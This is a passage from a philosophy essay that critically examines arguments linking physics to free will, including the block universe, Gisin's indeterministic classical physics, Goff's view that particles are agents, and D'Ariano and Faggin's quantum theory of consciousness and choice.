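The argument is weakest where it links what is simultaneous to what is real. Light from the vote will take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and nothing Alice or Bob does when they meet can affect the vote. Someone who believes in an open future can say that "now in Andromeda" is only a way of assigning dates, and that only events that could already have affected a person are settled for her. Alice and Bob agree on which events those are as they pass. One can also reject the argument by holding, as Bohm's followers do, that distant events have a single correct order. Relativity makes the block universe a natural view, but *Proposal for an experiment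 to demonstrate the block universe* (2016) states that no experiment has yet shown it directly.

Conway and Kochen think their theorem refutes the block universe by showing that the future is not determined. They argue that even the shape of space-time is not determined in advance, so "the stage is still being built while the show goes on". Their example is Theodore Roosevelt's decision to build the Panama Canal, which moved mountains and so changed the curvature of space.

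This is a mistake, because an event can be real without being determined. Suppose that a radium atom decayed by chance last Tuesday. The decay is now a settled part of history, but the state of the world on Monday didn't determine it. A decay next Tuesday can be just as real and just as undetermined. Determinism is a claim about how complete histories compare, and each history is a whole block. If two blocks are the same up to Monday but differ on Tuesday, determinism is false, even though both blocks are complete.

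Conway and Kochen compare the universe to a film. They imagine that people are living through its second showing, which would be determined even if the first was not. But in a film of a coin toss, the frames in which the coin lands are on the reel from the start, and the earlier frames still don't determine which side comes up, so a viewer who knows the result knows it from having seen the end.

The argument against the block universe does not depend on the theorem. Hermens points out that if experimenters are free in Conway and Kochen's sense, determinism is already false. If undetermined events could refute the block universe, the experimenters' choices alone would do so.

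The block universe therefore doesn't by itself support the consequence argument, which needs the past and the laws to imply what people do. The block universe implies only that there are truths about what people will do, and Fred may still be able to skip breakfast even if it is true that he will have toast. A libertarian can accept the block universe and say that Fred's undetermined choice helps make it the way it is. But libertarians who think Fred is free only if there is not yet a fact about what he will do must reject it.

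### From entanglement to predeterminism

In the *Skeptic* magazine article *Quantum Mechanics and the Block Universe*, Michael (2026) goes much further and infers that the universe is in essence predetermined, that this "upends the notion of free will", and that, as in the block universe, everything has already happened. He starts from the fact that nobody can use entangled particles to send messages faster than light, and suggests that this may be because nothing passes between the particles. Their properties could be predetermined, which would create the illusion of instant communication.

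Random theories rule out such messages just as well, and Bell's theorem casts doubt on predetermined properties before anything else. Adlam, in *In the quantum world, the future causes the past*, contrasts entangled particles with two socks in different cities, which match simply because they came from the same pair.

Bohm's theory and superdeterminism still allow predetermined outcomes, though *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* (Peacock, 2024) argues that superdeterminism has a problem. The evidence from entanglement doesn't favour predeterminism, since theories with random outcomes predict the same correlations. The block universe doesn't favour it either, because a block can contain chance events. Even if everything were predetermined, showing that nobody has free will would take a further argument, such as van Inwagen's.

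### A classical world with an open future

Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, argues that even Newton's equations leave the future open, unless one assumes that physical quantities have infinitely many exact digits. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026), which Gisin's collaborator Flavio Del Santo co-wrote, states more fully that classical determinism requires both equations with only one solution for each starting state and a starting state that is infinitely precise.

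A toy model of the weather shows why the digits matter. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 in binary, such as 0.1011..., and let the weather be rainy if the first digit is 0 and sunny if it is 1. At each step, x doubles and loses any whole-number part, so that every digit moves one place to the left and the first one drops out:

0.1011... → 0.011... → 0.11...

If each step takes a microsecond, the weather after about 17 minutes depends on roughly the billionth digit of the starting value. The rule is deterministic, but it gives a definite forecast only if that digit already has a value.

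Gisin argues that a finite volume can hold only a finite amount of information, because storing a digit takes some space. Numbers such as π and √2 satisfy this limit, because a short computer program can produce all their digits. But almost all real numbers have digits that no finite program can produce, so the position of a marble can't be such a number. In his view, only the first digits of the position are settled, and the rest acquire values as time passes. Predictions for a pendulum or a single planet orbiting the sun hardly change, because they don't depend on distant digits. Chaotic systems do depend on them, so their behavior becomes truly random.

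Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, develop this into a theory of finite-information quantities. They considered using only fractions instead, but all the digits of a fraction are fixed in advance, and the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would have no permissible length. In their theory, each binary digit has a propensity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its tendency to become 1. The first digits have propensities of 0 or 1, while digits far enough along have a propensity of one half. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) explains that a digit changes from potential to actual when its propensity reaches 0 or 1. Del Santo and Gisin admit that they still have to explain what makes this happen, and compare the difficulty to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics.

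Even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain how people control their choices. An undetermined digit in a chaotic brain raises the same problem of luck as a quantum event. The theory also doesn't rule out the block universe, which could contain the moment when each digit acquires its value.

Gisin also concedes that anyone can make an indeterministic theory deterministic by adding variables that fix every random outcome at the Big Bang. In his view, the distant digits of real numbers are hidden variables of this sort, like the particle positions in Bohm's theory. Classical mechanics makes the same predictions with or without these digits, so its success doesn't show which version is true.

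The main objection is that Gisin confuses a physical quantity with the number that represents it. Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, points out that the number for a pencil's length depends on whether one measures in centimetres or inches, while the length stays the same. Determinism requires the pencil to have a definite length, but not to contain an infinite string of digits.

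The point about units doesn't fully answer Gisin, because some numbers in physics don't depend on units. The ratio of one pencil's length to another's is the same in inches and centimetres, and the x in the weather model is a ratio of this kind. Kwok's distinction still matters, because Gisin's argument from storage is about how much information people can put into a volume and read out again. That argument would limit how exact the marble's position can be only if an exact position had to be stored somewhere, which Gisin assumes. Kwok leaves open whether a definite length would itself contain infinite information.

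## The claim that particles are agents

Even if nothing determines in advance how particles behave, that would not show that they are agents. Some philosophers and scientists think they are, mostly because of what they believe about minds and causes.

The Roman poet Lucretius connected the motion of atoms with voluntary action, but he did not treat atoms as agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lucretius*, his atoms fall through empty space at equal speeds, and occasionally one swerves by the smallest possible amount, at no fixed time or place. Without the swerve, atoms would never collide and form larger things. Lucretius adds that without it an endless chain of causes would leave no room for voluntary action. His atoms have only shape, size and weight. Sensation belongs to the living things they make up, so a swerving atom doesn't feel or want anything.

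Alfred North Whitehead went further in *Process and Reality* (1929). He thought that nature consists of brief events, which he called actual occasions, and that a lasting thing such as an electron is a series of them. Each occasion takes in the world before it, but that world leaves several possibilities open. *actual occasions* (2010) explains that the occasion's own perspective and aim settle which one becomes actual. No subject exists beforehand to settle this, because the occasion creates itself in settling it. This account avoids the endless series of earlier choices in Galen Strawson's argument, but it is hard to see how something could settle its own nature before it has one.

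Whitehead's followers attribute only slight freedom to electrons. Griffin, in *Whitehead’s Philosophy and Some General Notions of Physics and Biology*, suggests that physicists should call an electron's capacity for self-determination "negligible" instead of denying that it exists. He argues that a negligible capacity differs in kind from none, so this wording would let the same concepts apply to electrons and people. Being able to use the same concepts for both is a reason to want electrons to have this capacity, but it isn't evidence that they do.

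### Goff's pan-agentialism

Philip Goff starts from panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter everywhere. Physics describes mass and charge by how they make things behave, and Goff thinks this leaves open what they are in themselves. He proposes that they are very simple forms of experience. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, he adds pan-agentialism, the view that particles have the power libertarians call agent causation, meaning that a particle itself causes what it does and nothing causes it to do so.

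Philosophers usually define a causal power by a trigger and a result. A glass is fragile because a blow would make it break. In Goff's theory, a particle's power has a result but no trigger, and it operates when and only when the particle chooses. The particle responds to a "conscious inclination", a felt desire of the simplest kind. The particle doesn't understand what it brings about, and its only option may be something like "DO!", which it could in principle decline.

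This might seem to predict chaos. Goff explains the order in nature by comparing an adult with a small child. Anushka craves some cheese but believes that eating it is wrong, so she might do either. A child with the same craving, no contrary desire and no idea of moral reasons will certainly go for the cheese. Goff calls the general principle Desire Magnetism. A subject that responds only to its inclinations will inevitably do something if:

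- it has a strong inclination to do it;
- it has no inclination to do anything incompatible with it;
- it is able to do it, and is aware of this.

On Goff's account, particles always meet these conditions because earlier particles cause later ones to have the right inclinations. The equations of physics describe the resulting regularities. In his view, particles are free but "too stupid to do anything other than follow their inclinations".

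Goff admits that it sounds contradictory to say that a particle could have done otherwise although its behaviour was inevitable. He compares the particle to God, who is all-powerful and so could torture children, but is perfectly good and so never would. Likewise, a particle has the capacity not to act but never uses it. Goff holds that the past makes a free agent's action inevitable without compelling the agent.

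This concedes a great deal for a libertarian theory. If earlier events fix a particle's inclinations, and its inclinations fix what it does, then its behaviour is a function of earlier events, and it isn't free in Conway and Kochen's sense. A world of such particles could be deterministic. A compatibilist could accept an ability that earlier events guarantee will never be used.

Quantum probabilities don't solve the problem. Goff suggests building them into the result of the power. For example, an electron would choose to produce an outcome, and its power would yield "up" 36% of the time and "down" 64% of the time. But the electron's choice to act was inevitable, and it doesn't choose whether the outcome is "up" or "down".

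In his book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), Goff connects particles' inclinations with the pilot wave, the quantum state that guides them in Bohm's theory. A discussion of the book on Jadczyk's (2024) blog includes the objection that this guidance is a kind of mind control, which leaves the particle with no agency. Goff could answer that hunger inclines people to eat without controlling them. But people can refuse food when they are hungry, while a particle always moves as the pilot wave guides it.

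### What the view is meant to explain

Goff's main argument responds to an objection to agent causation that Randolph Clarke has discussed. Libertarians usually think that in most of nature earlier events compel later ones, but that people can start things without being compelled to. The objection is that it seems odd for a completely new kind of causation to appear with human beings. Goff replies that if particles already choose, there is only one kind of causation. He defends only the conditional claim that "if we are radically free, then probably particles are too", and doesn't claim to have shown that particles choose.

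The theory makes nature more uniform, but only by using "choice" for something very unlike human choice. Goff tries to connect the two with the example of a baby, who at first experiences its options as this or that, and later learns to think of them as raising an arm or reaching for a toy. Children may develop this way, but a baby, unlike Goff's particles, can have competing desires and make mistakes.

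In an interview with Big Think, Goff gives another reason for the view. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and progress in AI and robotics suggests that very complicated behaviour doesn't require experience. He asks why, then, evolution produced conscious animals rather than unconscious mechanisms that would survive equally well. His answer is that if matter by its nature responds rationally to what it experiences, richer experience will lead to more useful behaviour, so natural selection can favour it. The question is a good one, but it may have a simpler answer, that the mechanisms animals need for survival happen to be conscious.

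### D'Ariano and Faggin's theory

The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin start from information instead of particles. D'Ariano and Faggin (2020), in *Hard Problem and Free Will*, adopt four principles:

1. Consciousness is a system's experience of its own information and of how it processes that information.
2. Nobody can share an experience with anyone else, even in principle.
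3. A conscious system is always in a pure quantum state.
4. Experience consists of structured qualities, such as colours, pains and emotions.

They use the second principle to argue that experience is quantum. Anyone who could read information without disturbing it could copy and share it, and only classical information allows this. The third principle relies on the distinction between a state and somebody's knowledge of it. A coin under a hand is either heads or tails, even if an onlooker can only give each a probability of one half. A person likewise has one definite experience at a time, so D'Ariano and Faggin represent it by a pure state, which leaves out no information about the system. A mixed state would represent an outsider's partial knowledge.

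They call a will free if an outside observer's inability to predict it can't be put down to lack of knowledge. When a conscious system's state changes in a way that has several possible outcomes, they identify the actual outcome with the system's free choice. If ω₀ is the starting state and the operators O₁, O₂, ..., O_t represent the changes that occur, then

ω_t = O_t ... O₂O₁ω₀,

and the probability of the whole series of choices is ‖ω_t‖², the squared length of the final state. This is the Born rule applied one step after another, so the theory gives the choices exactly the statistics that physicists already expect from chance.

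D'Ariano and Faggin reply that the outcome is random only for others, since the system itself knows the outcome. But people can know what has happened to them without having controlled it. D'Ariano and Faggin's definition also assumes that nobody can predict quantum outcomes because nothing settles them beforehand, but in Bohm's theory something does. They reject explanations that rely on distant influences as "artificial", but this preference doesn't refute those explanations.

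The theory's account of memory is also problematic. D'Ariano and Faggin hold that memories are classical, and suggest that a person memorises an experience by repeatedly preparing its quantum state and measuring the copies. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, object that this conflicts with the no-cloning theorem, under which no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

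The reason is that quantum evolution is linear. Suppose a machine copies "up" as (up)(up) and "down" as (down)(down). If someone feeds it the state [(up) + (down)]/√2, linearity requires it to produce

[(up)(up) + (down)(down)]/√2.

This is an entangled pair, not two particles that are each in the original state. The brain could copy experiences if they always came from a known set of distinguishable states, such as just "up" and "down". But then others could copy them too, and the argument from privacy would fail.

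### Whether an electron meets the conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, propose three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. It must mark itself off as an individual, be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by a norm of its own. They test the conditions on simple cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
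|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts are about the particular interaction, so a person with a tremor can still be an agent in other things she does.

A bacterium is an individual because it constantly produces and repairs itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. An electron does nothing comparable, and may not be an individual even in a weaker sense. The mathematician Hermann Weyl remarked that one cannot "demand an alibi of an electron", meaning that we can't say which electron is which. If you put two coins at random into two boxes, there are four possible arrangements. Two of these have one coin in each box, and they count separately because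 swapping the coins makes a difference. For two electrons and two available quantum states, there is only one arrangement, with an electron in each state, and swapping them doesn't produce another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains that physics also allows electrons to be individuals. Perhaps swapping them makes a difference, but the laws restrict which joint states they can be in. If two electrons always have opposite spins, there must be two of them, since nothing has a spin opposite to its own. But this doesn't identify which is which. If one of two electrons made a choice yesterday, there may be no fact about which of them made it.

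Defenders can say that the agent is something other than a particle. Goff speaks of particles only for simplicity, and allows that the basic conscious things may be fields. But physicists normally describe all electrons as belonging to one field, so the agent might be as large as the universe. Whitehead's agents are events, which don't need to keep an identity over time. That removes the difficulty about yesterday's choice, but it also means that no electron is an agent that lasts from one choice to the next.

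The condition about activity is also hard for an electron to meet. Write S for the state of a system and E for the state of its environment. Any two things that affect each other obey equations of the form

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E).

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent also changes some of the conditions, p, under which the interaction takes place, so that at certain times

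Δp = H(S).

A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in much the same way, but the diver used her muscles to start the fall. When an electron passes through a magnet, the magnet deflects the electron, and the electron pushes back very slightly. The first two equations describe this, and nothing in the physics corresponds to the third. Goff can say that the electron also makes a choice, but he has to add that choice to the physics.

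The norm is the greatest difficulty. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, planets can't "fail" to follow the laws of nature. A bacterium can fail to find food, and it dies if this goes on too long. Goff might say that an electron's norm is to follow its inclinations, and Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024) quotes him as calling this rational behaviour. But under Desire Magnetism, a particle always follows its inclinations unless something removes them or its ability to act. It can't get this wrong, so following its inclinations isn't a norm.

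These criteria don't require life or human-like intentions, so they aren't obviously biased against simple agents, though a defender could still reject them as designed for organisms and robots. Adlam and her co-authors mention one looser definition, from a standard AI textbook, that counts a thermostat as a simple agent because it responds to temperature by a fixed rule. Perhaps an electron is an agent in some such sense, but that doesn't give it free will, just as it doesn't give a thermostat free will.

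Adlam and colleagues use stricter criteria, under which an agent must build a model of its world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They argue that no purely quantum system can do this. Building a model requires copying information from the environment, and comparing actions requires copying the model, but a purely quantum system can't perfectly copy unknown states. Even with unlimited perfect copies, the linearity of quantum mechanics would prevent the system from reliably choosing the best action. They tried four small quantum circuits meant to turn unknown states into a target state. On average the results matched the target with a fidelity of about two-thirds, where 1 is perfect and a random state scores one half. Agency on this definition needs classical resources, which a lone electron doesn't have.

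### How many small agents could make one choice

Panpsychists face the combination problem, which is to explain how simple minds could form a single complex one. William James illustrated it in 1890 with twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody thinks of the whole sentence.

The same problem arises for choices. Suppose Sarah raises her hand to ask a question after a talk. If every particle in her body follows its own inclination, and together these movements raise her hand, then no particle has chosen to ask a question. An election can produce one result from many choices, but voters know what they are voting for, while particles don't know that there is a talk.

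Goff distinguishes two ways a larger mind might arise. It might be nothing more than its parts, as a party is nothing more than people dancing and drinking, or it might be something new that its parts bring into being, like a demon that wizards summon with a ritual dance. He thinks pan-agentialists will probably choose the second option. On that view, part of Sarah's brain is a fundamental thing with its own causal powers, and because she understands reasons and her particles don't, her behaviour can differ from what their inclinations alone would produce.

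This makes the choice Sarah's rather than her particles'. Their agency shows at most that hers is not a completely new kind of power. It is also unclear what happens to the particles when she acts for a reason. They inevitably follow their inclinations, so she must either change those inclinations or somehow move the particles against them.

Why Evolution Is True's *Panpsychism* (2020) dismisses as magic Goff's appeal to "basic principles of nature" that combine minds. This dismissal is too hasty, because every theory has some principles that it doesn't explain. But a useful principle would let us work out which groups of particles form a new agent.

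D'Ariano and Faggin offer such a principle. They define a mind as a composite system that is in a pure state, changes in a way that keeps it pure, and has no smaller part that meets the same conditions. If two systems are entangled, neither has a pure state of its own, so only the pair can be a mind. Two systems that are not entangled can be separate minds if each is in a pure state. Quantum interactions can merge minds, and measurements can separate them again.

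The principle is precise, but its consequences are strange. Alice's and Bob's entangled electrons could form a single mind three kilometres across, until Alice or Bob makes a measurement. The principle is also hard to apply to brains. Any quantum interaction with the surroundings would merge a person's mind with something larger, so D'Ariano and Faggin require the mind's contact with the world to be purely classical. They think a single experience takes about a second to form, vastly longer than Tegmark estimates superpositions in the brain would last. The theory therefore requires a part of the brain that is extremely well protected from its surroundings, and nobody has found one.

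Even then, the principle specifies which mind makes the choice but doesn't explain how multiple choices become one. The smaller minds stop being separate when they merge, and the larger mind's choice is just another quantum outcome.

### Whether any observation could count

No experiment on single particles could support Goff's view over its rivals, because he designed it to fit the same equations. He replies that observations are not the only data. Nobody can observe another person's experiences, but everyone knows from their own case that experience exists. He thinks a theory of reality should be the simplest one that accounts for both this and experimental results. Goff also thinks some philosophers may reasonably treat free will as a further datum. He addresses his argument for pan-agentialism to them, and agrees that someone who accepts only observational data should reject it.

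The view does have consequences for brains. If Anushka can act for reasons in the way Goff describes, someone who knew all the laws of physics and the position of every particle in her body still could not predict whether she will eat the cheese. So evidence that the laws governing particles account for everything in the brain would count against him, as he acknowledges. David Papineau argued in 2001 that scientists have never found an event in the brain that physics can't explain, so there probably aren't any. Goff answers that Papineau doesn't say in detail what scientists would observe if a part of the brain did have causal powers of its own. The reply is fair, but Goff doesn't say what they would observe either.

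The evidence could also support Goff's view only indirectly. If neuroscientists found that brains depart from the laws governing their particles, this would support the view that people have special causal powers. But a dualist who thinks electrons are mindless would expect the same finding.

D'Ariano and Faggin suggest several experiments on human experience. One would look for violations of Bell's inequality in the brain. Measurements at points three centimetres apart would have to take place within a tenth of a nanosecond of each other to rule out a signal between them. Another would look for experiences that exclude each other as quantum measurements do. Their example is the hidden shape in a *Magic Eye* picture, which can look convex or concave but not both at once. But a classical system can also settle into one of two states, so the picture alone shows nothing about quantum mechanics.

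They also propose testing how accurately people remember an experience. If the experience is a quantum state with d distinguishable alternatives, and attention provides M copies of it, the best possible average fidelity of the memory is

(M + 1)/(M + d).

For d = 2, this is two-thirds with one copy and nine-tenths with eight. Psychologists could use people's performance to estimate d, but only by assuming that experience is quantum. A violation of Bell's inequality would be much stronger evidence of quantum processes in the brain, but it wouldn't show that anyone had chosen the outcomes, since chance could also produce the violation.
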